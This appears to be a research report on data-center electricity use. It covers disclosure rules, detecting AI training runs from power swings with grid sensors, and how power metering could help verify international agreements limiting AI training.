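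The accountability argument for disclosure is about who pays for grid upgrades. Regulators can charge data centers for the upgrades they cause only if they know which customers are data centers and how much power they need. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues for greater transparency from data centers. Heinrich's office says BAAJA could make data centers contribute about $55 billion to transmission over a decade, around $35 billion more than under current policy. Publishing each site's figures would let residents and consumer groups check the charges, but a regulator with confidential access could calculate them without publication.

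Companies object that a competitor could use the disclosures to work out their computing capacity, which is partly true. Based on the ratios of computing capacity to power at current Chinese and American sites, a site with 100 MW of IT power could have anywhere from about 48,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents. A competitor who knew which chips the owner used could narrow that range considerably. But Epoch AI already publishes such estimates from satellite images, so for the largest sites an annual electricity figure would mostly refine existing estimates. The objection is stronger for hourly data, which could show when a company started, paused or finished a large job.

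The security argument for withholding records also depends on the type of record. An attacker can find a data center covering several city blocks without electricity statistics, and its annual consumption would be little help in planning an attack. A model of the surrounding network could show which lines and substations the site depends on, so it makes sense to restrict access to that model.

The EIA publishes the output of individual power plants as small as 1 MW, with their names and locations. Under its November proposal, the public would still know more about a 1 MW plant than about a 1,000 MW data center. Because the plant rules normally cover generators at any site connected to the grid, a data center's own turbines could appear by name in federal statistics while its total consumption stayed confidential. The difference exists because power companies have traditionally faced more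 regulation than their customers, but that tradition began when few customers used as much electricity as a city.

A better reason for confidentiality is that companies may answer more honestly. They have less reason to exaggerate, understate or sue if they know that neither competitors nor regulators will see their forms. Jeremy Wallace trusted China's electricity statistics for a similar reason. Publishing each site's annual total a year or two later would weaken this protection, though probably less than publishing current totals. The EIA could look for false answers by comparing the totals with utilities' billing records.

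## Power swings during training and what grid sensors can measure

The best electrical evidence that a known data center is training a model is how its power draw changes from second to second, because training makes thousands of chips compute and pause in unison.

### Why power rises and falls during training

A large training run repeats a cycle called an iteration. Each chip processes a share of a small batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results so every copy of the model stays identical. None can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished. The chips draw close to their maximum power while calculating and much less while waiting, so the whole site's load rises and falls with each iteration.

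Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 servers in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one cycle every five seconds and three every second. They write that a single data center's load can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases. However, the published waveform comes from server racks, not from a meter where a site joins the grid.

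Estimates of how far each chip's power falls differ widely. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, gives a drop of 80 percent for an H100. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use about 30 percent, based on published measurements. If chips account for half the load of a 100 MW site, an 80 percent drop implies swings of 40 MW, and a 30 percent drop implies swings of 15 MW.

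Serving users produces a different pattern, because each group of servers answers its own requests at its own pace. Suppose 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt. The variation in their total load depends on whether they move together:

synchronized: 10,000 × 1 kW = 10 MW

independent: √10,000 × 1 kW = 0.1 MW

The ups and downs in the independent servers' power use mostly cancel out. This is consistent with Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), which reports that training causes repeated fluctuations across a whole facility and inference does not. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, tends to produce intermittent bursts.

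### Why operators smooth the swings

Parts of a power grid have natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of them can build up a large oscillation. According to Choukse and colleagues, these frequencies are below 1 Hz for long transmission lines, roughly 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighboring generators, and about 7 Hz or higher for the shafts of large turbines. Prolonged resonance can crack a turbine shaft. In January 2019 an unstable power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that ended only when operators shut the unit down. The plant's swings were about 200 MW, and Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce much larger swings.

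Some utilities now limit the swings. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Southern Company, which runs grids in the southeastern United States, allows a large customer up to 10 MW of variation at any frequency from 0.1 to 5 Hz. That is 1 percent of a gigawatt site's load.

Operators can smooth power swings by giving chips filler calculations while they wait, setting a minimum power draw for each chip, or putting batteries in the racks. In a simulation, Choukse and colleagues applied a minimum of 90 percent of the chips' rated power to their measured waveform, and energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Power could still vary by 20 percent because chips can briefly exceed their rating, so a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on swings with this method alone.

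*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that filler calculations completely removed the pulses from a real training cluster. The cloud company Oracle chose a similar method. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the smoothing feature built into some Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, but Choukse and colleagues expected it to last a reasonable time compared with a chip's usual five years. Smoothing weakens the signal an outside analyst would look for.

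### Which instruments are fast enough

An instrument needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a regular swing, so a one-second cycle requires at least two readings a second. Averaging can also hide the swing. If a meter averages over exactly one second, each reading covers one high phase and one low phase, so all the readings are about the same. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, their software detected nearly all training runs from two readings a second but only 33 percent from one. It detected 32 percent when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second.

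Ordinary electricity meters are too slow to record the power swings during training. A 15-minute reading averages 900 one-second cycles, which removes the swings, but it can still show whether the load follows the working day.

The most useful existing instrument is the phasor measurement unit (PMU), a sensor that usually reports the voltage and current at a substation 30 or 60 times a second. Precise clocks synchronize the sensors' readings, so engineers can compare readings from places hundreds of miles apart. NASPI, a North American forum on these sensors, says they are widely used for oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, which covers most of the range that Choukse and colleagues measured.

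Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are less accurate for faster oscillations. *Does Synchrophasor Attenuation Preclude Detection of High-Frequency Oscillations?* (2026) finds in simulations that PMUs can still detect these oscillations reliably but underestimate their size. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), at a US national laboratory, recommend adding point-on-wave recorders, which capture the shape of the electrical wave. Continuous recording produces so much data that it is difficult to store and transmit.

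| Instrument | Typical readings | Can it follow a one-second cycle? | Who normally has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly meter | One total a month | No | Utility and customer |
| Interval meter | One average every 15 to 60 minutes | No | Utility and customer; sometimes the market operator |
| PMU | 30 or 60 a second | Yes | Utility or grid operator |
| Point-on-wave recorder | Hundreds or thousands a second | Yes | Utility or grid operator |
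| Household plug-in sensor | Many during each 60 Hz wave | Only if the swing disturbs the home's supply | Company that runs the sensors |

### A training site on Dominion's grid

The best evidence from a working grid comes from Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia. In July 2025 a line went out of service in an area with many data centers, and engineers noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on the line still supplying the area. They suspected the outage had made the grid unstable. The utility's ordinary control system sampled too slowly to follow the swings, so an overload alarm went off intermittently.

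In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) used PMU data to trace the swings to a 100 MW data center. The swings on the surrounding lines closely matched those on one of the site's two supply connections, and the way voltage and power changed together confirmed that the swings came from the site. Its load had already been rising and falling every 2.5 seconds before the outage, which only forced all the area's power onto one line.

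The size of these swings fits the 30 percent drop per chip better than the 80 percent drop. The match may be a coincidence, because part of the site could have been idle or doing other work. An analyst therefore couldn't count the chips from the size of the swings.

The researchers then examined about a year of data, starting when the connection began operating in June 2024. The load cycled at 0.7 Hz in the first summer but not afterward. The most common frequency over the whole period was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz pattern appeared only after nearly a year. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

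A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), calls the site an AI training load and attributes shifts in its power pattern to changes in how the operator schedules and divides the training work. The researchers built software to detect when the pattern changes, and in a three-hour record it correctly marked the start and end of all five bursts of one kind of activity. A utility could use this to detect when a customer starts running something different. The result is weaker evidence that a utility could identify training at an unfamiliar site, because the researchers already knew this site was training AI.

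The swings also faded quickly with distance. At the next large substation, they divided among several lines and transformers. The nearest power plant, with four generators and 700 MW of capacity, showed no noticeable response. A sensor would probably have to be at the data center's own substation, or on a line that feeds it, to show the pattern clearly.

Much larger swings could travel farther. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) simulated a 1 Hz cycle in data center demand, and the same cycle appeared in the frequency of the whole grid, which anyone can measure at a wall outlet. In the most extreme case, the frequency moved up and down by about 0.5 Hz.

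An event in July 2026 suggests that current conditions are far from that case. Data centers in Virginia suddenly switched about 3,800 MW of load to backup power, and Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz, up from the normal 60. Scaled proportionally, a 15 MW swing would change the frequency by about 0.0004 Hz. This estimate is rough, because a grid responds differently to a repeated swing than to a single loss. But changes in supply and demand routinely move the frequency by hundredths of a hertz, so a distant sensor would have great difficulty detecting a site like Dominion's.

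### Recognizing training from a power trace

Several experiments have tried to identify what a computer is doing from its power use. The most accurate ones measured power at or inside the chip.

Gargiulo (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) placed a current probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

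*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings from the chip's own sensors, collected from 93 training, 40 inference and 19 other workloads. Kimpson and colleagues cite 98.2 percent accuracy for this approach with one reading per second. The readings include memory use and how busy the chip is, neither of which a power meter can measure.

Such results are weak evidence of what a utility could detect. Gargiulo's classifier recognized training partly by the step in which the software updates the model, and the useful signals extended up to about 20,000 Hz. A PMU reporting 60 times a second cannot record changes that fast. The slower swing that a grid sensor could record comes from chips waiting for one another, so it hardly exists on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the power of a single Nvidia A100 by only about 0.4 percent.

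The researchers tested the facility-level signal in a simulation of a data center running one large job and eight small ones. Their software searches for a regular cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of the large training runs from five minutes of readings. When the main job was inference, it raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a site that only served users would trigger about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduced the number of false alarms by combining the results from many periods before deciding.

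The simulation may be too favorable. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so the researchers built their own model of inference without checking it against a real site. They also searched for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The most common cycle at Dominion's training site was 0.2 Hz, so the software might have missed it unless it picked up weaker components at multiples of that frequency. Searching at lower frequencies requires longer recordings.

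Other computing jobs and faulty equipment can also produce regular swings. Kimpson and colleagues mention scientific programs that repeat the same calculation, and inference jobs that process large batches of questions together. At another Dominion data center, which was not training AI, a fault in the backup power equipment caused oscillations above 14 Hz for more than two hours. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) had to analyze several months of data to understand them. Even a correctly detected training run may be a smaller, permitted one, and the cycle alone doesn't show how large the model is. An operator can also make detection less reliable by disguising a run, though this usually takes extra computing time or makes the model learn less efficiently.

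### Distorted power in homes near data centers

A national map made from household sensor data already shows electrical disturbances near American data centers, but it measures harmonic distortion rather than power swings during training. US grid voltage normally follows a smooth 60 Hz wave. Electronic equipment that draws current unevenly adds smaller waves, called harmonics, at multiples of that frequency. These distort the supply and can damage appliances.

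Bloomberg analyzed readings from about 770,000 Whisker Labs plug-in sensors from February to October 2024 and compared the sensors' locations with data on large data centers from the research firm DC Byte. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of major data center activity, according to heise online's *AI energy hunger*. Data Center Dynamics reports that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles. In the Chicago area, over a third of the sensors had high average readings for nine months, according to CleanTechnica.

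These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all monitored homes were equally close. Data centers cluster around large cities, where many people live and factories, offices and solar panels also add harmonics. If three-quarters of all the sensors were within 50 miles of a large data center, the second result would be what we would expect by chance.

The utilities Dominion and ComEd, which serves Chicago, objected that sensors in homes do not accurately measure harmonics on the grid. This account comes from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a blog of chatbot summaries of articles, so the wording may not be exact. The objection is reasonable because a home's own appliances and its neighbors' can distort the voltage at an outlet. However, averages over thousands of homes are less affected than a single reading, and CleanTechnica notes that the sensors record more local detail than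 utilities normally have to report.

Even if data centers caused all of the distortion, the map would not show where companies train AI, because power supplies can produce harmonics whether a server is training a model or storing photographs. To identify training, an analyst would need second-by-second changes in voltage at a home close to the site, and Dominion's measurements suggest that few homes would be close enough.

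### Who could take the measurements

In a market grid, the utility is best placed to detect training because it could look for it without the customer's help. Outsiders rarely see the data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) created artificial PMU records in *Synthesize Phasor Measurement Unit Data Using Large-Scale Electric Network Models* because utilities treated the real ones as highly confidential. Dominion's engineers published their findings voluntarily but replaced substation names with letters.

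Outsiders can also build their own network without needing the utility's permission, as Whisker Labs did by putting sensors in customers' homes. These sensors can measure only the electricity that reaches the home, not the current flowing to the data center.

A state-owned grid company such as State Grid could go further with the same instruments by installing them at the substations of every large data center in its territory and comparing the records. PMUs are also used outside market grids and wealthy countries. *Situational Awareness in Indian Power Grid using Synchrophasor Data* (2024) describes how engineers used them to trace oscillations through western India during a blackout.

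A foreign analyst would not have these records, and a private network of household sensors in China would depend on residents near the data center and on the authorities' tolerance. Satellites cannot measure the power swings, because an image captures a single moment and cooling equipment responds too slowly to follow a one-second cycle. Without leaked data, the analyst would probably need the government's agreement to place a fast meter at the site.

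## Electricity monitoring in proposals for international AI agreements

Researchers who fear that the most powerful AI models could cause a catastrophe have proposed international agreements under which countries would limit or monitor the training of such models. Governments would want to check that the others were complying. Under several proposals, they would use electricity data to search for undeclared data centers or to check what is happening inside declared ones. An agreement could permit foreign inspectors to install a meter at a data center.

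### What the proposals ask of electricity data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the subject, lists energy monitoring among "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that a country can use without the other side's permission. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices. Analysts would then estimate the number of computing operations at a site from its energy consumption. Wasil and colleagues hoped this would reveal both undeclared data centers and forbidden training at known ones.

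Wasil and colleagues cite economists' use of electricity data to question China's GDP figures as a precedent. This precedent is weak because the economists worked with national and provincial totals, not single sites. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe two uses for electricity data. Intelligence agencies would study power grids for signs of hidden data centers. At declared sites, inspectors would compare actual power draw with what the declared chips should need, a check that Scher and Thiergart call "power accounting". They also suggest a registry of data centers, which might cover every site that uses more than 1 MW.

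Proposals for international AI agreements would rely mainly on tracking AI chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centers, most of them without AI chips. A government might also refuse to let foreigners inspect a data center that runs its classified networks.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose putting power meters inside declared data centers, with the owner's cooperation. They would look for hidden clusters through records of who holds each chip, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, with satellite images and inspections as supplements. They do not use electricity for this search because, they argue, power has too many other uses, and accounting for all of it would mean prying into activities unrelated to AI. An intelligence agency might well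 study grid data in its search, but the plan does not depend on it.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and report that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes power monitoring for both purposes. Five of the eight would use power monitoring to find hidden facilities, and six would use satellites.

| Proposal | Finding hidden sites | Checking declared sites |
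|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Grid data from espionage or measuring devices | The same data, converted into computing operations |
| Scher and Thiergart | Grid analysis by intelligence agencies | Power accounting by inspectors |
| Baker and colleagues | No separate role for electricity | Meters on servers or racks, with the owner's cooperation |
| Harack and colleagues | Power monitoring | Power measurements outside the chips |

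Koopmanschap and Barten assume that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, whereas Wasil and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to succeed without it. Both could be right, depending on the data needed. A spy might obtain a list of large customers, but is unlikely to get continuous, trustworthy readings from every substation in a country.

### Power meters inside a declared data center

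At a declared site, inspectors know the location and can ask the owner how many chips are there. A single meter for the whole building is enough for a first check. If the owner declares 10,000 H100s, the building should draw 10.6 to 12.6 MW, based on loads researchers have measured during training and depending on cooling and other overhead. A reading of 15 MW would leave at least 2.4 MW unexplained, enough for about 1,900 more H100s.

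A reading of 12 MW would be harder to interpret because it fits both 10,000 chips in a building with ordinary overhead and about 11,300 in a very efficient one. Unless inspectors measured the overhead separately, they could miss more than a thousand chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is also difficult if a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers.

An owner who declares the correct number of chips could still use them for forbidden training. Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting" to detect this. Meters on the power supply of each server or rack would record how many hours the chips were running. The owner would declare the jobs the chips had run, and inspectors would check those claims, for example by rerunning small samples, and then see whether the declared jobs accounted for nearly all the recorded hours.

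Suppose the meters record 1 million chip-hours on H100s, and the owner declares one training run of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. If the chips achieved half of that, the calculation is:

10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3,600) = 556,000 chip-hours

That leaves 444,000 chip-hours unexplained. If the chips ran at only 30 percent of their maximum performance, the same run would account for 926,000 chip-hours, and almost none would be unexplained. Baker and colleagues say utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so the result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. They would have inspectors assume efficient use, which makes it harder to hide a job but could make an honest, inefficient owner look guilty. To avoid that, inspectors could help the owner run its chips more efficiently.

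Two other methods rely more on the power readings. Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips consumed, although the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's speed and temperature. They could also compare the power pattern with the one expected from the declared job.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the owner's code while recording the power draw and network traffic of an approved job. Monitors then only need to check that later readings match. This is more promising than applying a classifier developed elsewhere, because the reference readings come from the machines being monitored. But the inspector has to see the code again whenever the work changes substantially, and the owner may consider that code its most valuable secret.

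A few standard meters can measure a whole data center, but more precise monitoring, with individual readings for every AI chip, would take millions of sensors worldwide. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips leave a margin of error, so they consider them suitable for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. To prevent the meters from being used for spying, both sides could examine their design, and inspectors could read them on site under the owner's supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already works this way.

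### How smaller sites blend in

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that escaped it. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. The other two tasks involve chips that inspectors already know about or can track from a small number of factories. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

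To see where the search breaks down, Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of three sizes with the other customers and buildings that resemble them.

An AI cluster drawing 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, can be mistaken for a factory, a large campus or another data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. The EIA also lists 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which could be confused with AI clusters too, since some can draw up to 500 MW.

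A cluster of about 1,000 H100s draws about 1 MW, similar to a large hospital, a hotel, a cold-storage warehouse or a supermarket with a lot of refrigeration. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above 1 MW between roughly 1,325 and 30,000. Strictly, the lower limit should be 335, because the number above 10 MW could be that low. The range is too wide to help much in planning a search, and it doesn't include the other buildings with similar loads.

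About 100 H100s draw 100 kilowatts and fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 2023 estimate is that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers are above this size, but such a load could go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States alone.

| Hidden site | Average load | What it resembles in electricity records | Number of similar facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
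| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Smelters, chip plants, Bitcoin mines, other data centers | 335–1,325 data centers worldwide, plus industry and mines |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | Up to 30,000 data centers worldwide, plus other businesses |
| 100 H100s | 100 kW | Ordinary mid-size businesses | Millions in the United States |

Satellite images become less useful at about the same point. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but it usually has cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have them. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel. A 100 kW site needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

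The best test of this limit comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, especially since the sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW. The results for large data centers also don't show how many ordinary buildings the classifier would flag by mistake.

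Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10 MW limit rests on this one study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but someone with better images or more time might find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could still hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide. An owner could also generate its own power, as xAI did in Memphis.

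Scher and Thiergart say that searching for data centers may work above about 50,000 AI chips, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten give for concealed sites. The figure seems more pessimistic because Scher and Thiergart assume that a government with a large budget is trying to avoid detection.

### Why most alarms would be false

Hidden clusters would be rare, so software that searched for them would produce mostly false alarms, as it would with ordinary data centers. Suppose a country has five hidden 10 MW clusters and 1,000 other customers with similar loads. Software that examines meter data flags 80 percent of the hidden clusters and only 5 percent of the others. It would flag:

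hidden clusters: 5 × 0.80 = 4

other customers: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

Only 4 of the 54 flagged sites, or about 7 percent, would be hidden clusters. Inspectors could still visit all 54. If a better version reduced the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, it would flag 14 sites, 4 of which would be hidden clusters.

As sites get smaller, false alarms soon become too numerous to manage. The next table uses the same five hidden clusters and error rates, assuming 20,000 similar customers at 1 MW and 2 million at 100 kW.

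| Size of each hidden cluster | Similar customers | False alarms | Share of flagged sites that are hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 1,000 | 50 | 7% |
| 1 MW | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 kW | 2 million | 100,000 | 0.004% |

This may overstate how well the software would work, because small clusters would probably be harder to recognize and would have to be distinguished from a larger number of other sites.

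A search that finds nothing is also less reassuring for small sites, because the software is less likely to flag them. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is hiding one cluster, and inspectors visit every flagged site without finding it. That chance falls to about 2 percent if the software would flag such a cluster 80 percent of the time, but only to about 8 percent if it would flag one 20 percent of the time.

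### Combining electricity with other evidence

A second source of evidence can remove many false alarms. Suppose analysts also have satellite software with the same error rates, and they investigate only sites that both methods flag. If the errors are unrelated, they can expect to find 3.2 of the five hidden clusters, with 2.5 false alarms. More than half of the sites they investigate would then be hidden clusters, but they would miss more clusters than with meter data alone.

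Satellite images and power data are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. An image could easily rule out a paper mill, but a Bitcoin mine or an ordinary data center resembles an AI cluster in both sources, with a steady load and a lot of cooling equipment. Suppose all 50 false alarms in the meter data come from such sites, and the satellite software flags 80 percent of them, the same rate as for hidden clusters. Forty false alarms would remain, and real clusters would still make up about 7 percent of the flagged sites. Analysts would need a different kind of evidence, such as the customer's name or the delivery of AI chips.

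Chip records can also put an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, which could not contain more chips than are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would draw about a gigawatt if each needed as much power as an H100, so the records would have to improve considerably before they could rule out a large cluster.

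Whistleblowers are also useful because an employee may know about a cluster that looks like a warehouse from above. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Investigators might first receive a tip, then use electricity records to check whether the suspected building draws far more power than its supposed business needs.

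An on-site visit is the most direct way to settle the remaining cases, since an inspector can immediately tell a room of servers from a cold store. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer is unsatisfactory. In extreme cases, the other side could demand that some declared clusters shut down while the investigation continues. The agreement could treat refusal of a visit as a violation.

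### Proposed thresholds and detectable sizes

Some proposals would regulate clusters far too small to find through electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on computing speed from three 2025 proposals: Aaron Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The first is separate from Scher's report with Thiergart. The table converts the limits to approximate loads, assuming each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 1 kilowatt.

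| Proposal | What happens above the limit | Limit | Approximate load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | License required | 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 kW |
| Aguirre | License required | 10¹⁸ operations a second | 1 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban | 10¹⁹ operations a second | 10 MW |
| Aguirre | Ban | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100 MW |

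Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about as much power as four Texas homes at the peak hour, so no utility could identify them by their electricity use. Of the five limits, only the two bans fall in the range where a search of electricity records or satellite images has a reasonable chance of success.

Limits on the total computing in a training run lead to a similar result. The Scher proposal bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the other two ban runs above 10²⁷. If a run lasted 90 days and the chips achieved half their maximum speed, 10²⁴ operations would take about 260 H100s and 260 kW, while 10²⁷ would take about 257,000 H100s and 260 MW. The stricter limit would therefore be nearly impossible to enforce by monitoring the grid, but violating the looser one would require a very large power supply.

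The stricter limit could still be enforceable. The Scher proposal would move AI chips into monitored facilities, so enforcement would depend on knowing where the chips are. Power meters could then help inspectors check those facilities, including whether chips that should be off are drawing power.

Detectable violations will also become rarer as technology improves. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates from 2024 that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three, and chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt. If both trends held, a model that needed a 10 MW cluster would need about 2.1 MW a year later and 0.4 MW after two years.

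A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 data centers. Each data center would draw about 6 MW, which they consider too little for a useful search. Communication between distant sites makes training less efficient, but they expect that a government determined to break the agreement would accept this loss of efficiency.

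### Unequal burdens on open and closed countries

If an international AI agreement relied on public records to monitor electricity use, an American violation would be more likely to be discovered than a Chinese one. In the United States, analysts can learn a great deal from local records before an inspection, as outsiders did in Memphis. Far fewer such records are public in China. American officials could reasonably object to accepting a restriction when they could not verify that China was following it too.

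Despite American openness, the US government has no complete set of records to hand over, because the meter data are scattered among utilities. The EIA could not use answers to its proposed survey to enforce a treaty, so Congress would probably have to pass new legislation. China's government controls its grid companies, so it could probably supply a list of every large customer much sooner.

The same control would let the government leave a cluster off the list. Local officials in Fuzhou disguised a 200 MW cryptocurrency mine in official statistics, and a national government would have far more power to make the records consistent. A false list might be worse than no list if it persuaded the other side to stop looking.

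Foreign inspectors could test such a list by installing their own meters at randomly chosen substations. Suppose the country has 400 large substations and inspectors check 20. If the country has falsified the records for one substation, inspectors have a 5 percent chance of checking it. If it has falsified the records for 20, they have about a 65 percent chance of checking at least one of them. Random checks are therefore good for detecting widespread falsification but poor for finding a single hidden cluster, unless inspectors can use satellite images or a tip to decide where to look.

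Equal inspection rights would reduce the imbalance. If each side could visit the same number of sites, the United States would learn more than China would, because much of what Chinese inspectors saw in America would already be public. A secretive government therefore gives up more by agreeing to inspections and may demand something in return.

The burden can also be unequal because one country has more computing to monitor. Scher and Thiergart imagine an agreement that applies mainly to the United States, because it holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China fears that it will use them to gain a decisive advantage. The imbalance would be the purpose of such an agreement, and China might offer concessions elsewhere in return.

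Both governments would worry about revealing secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing countries or companies to expose their secrets. Metering electricity is less intrusive than reading code. A list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger.
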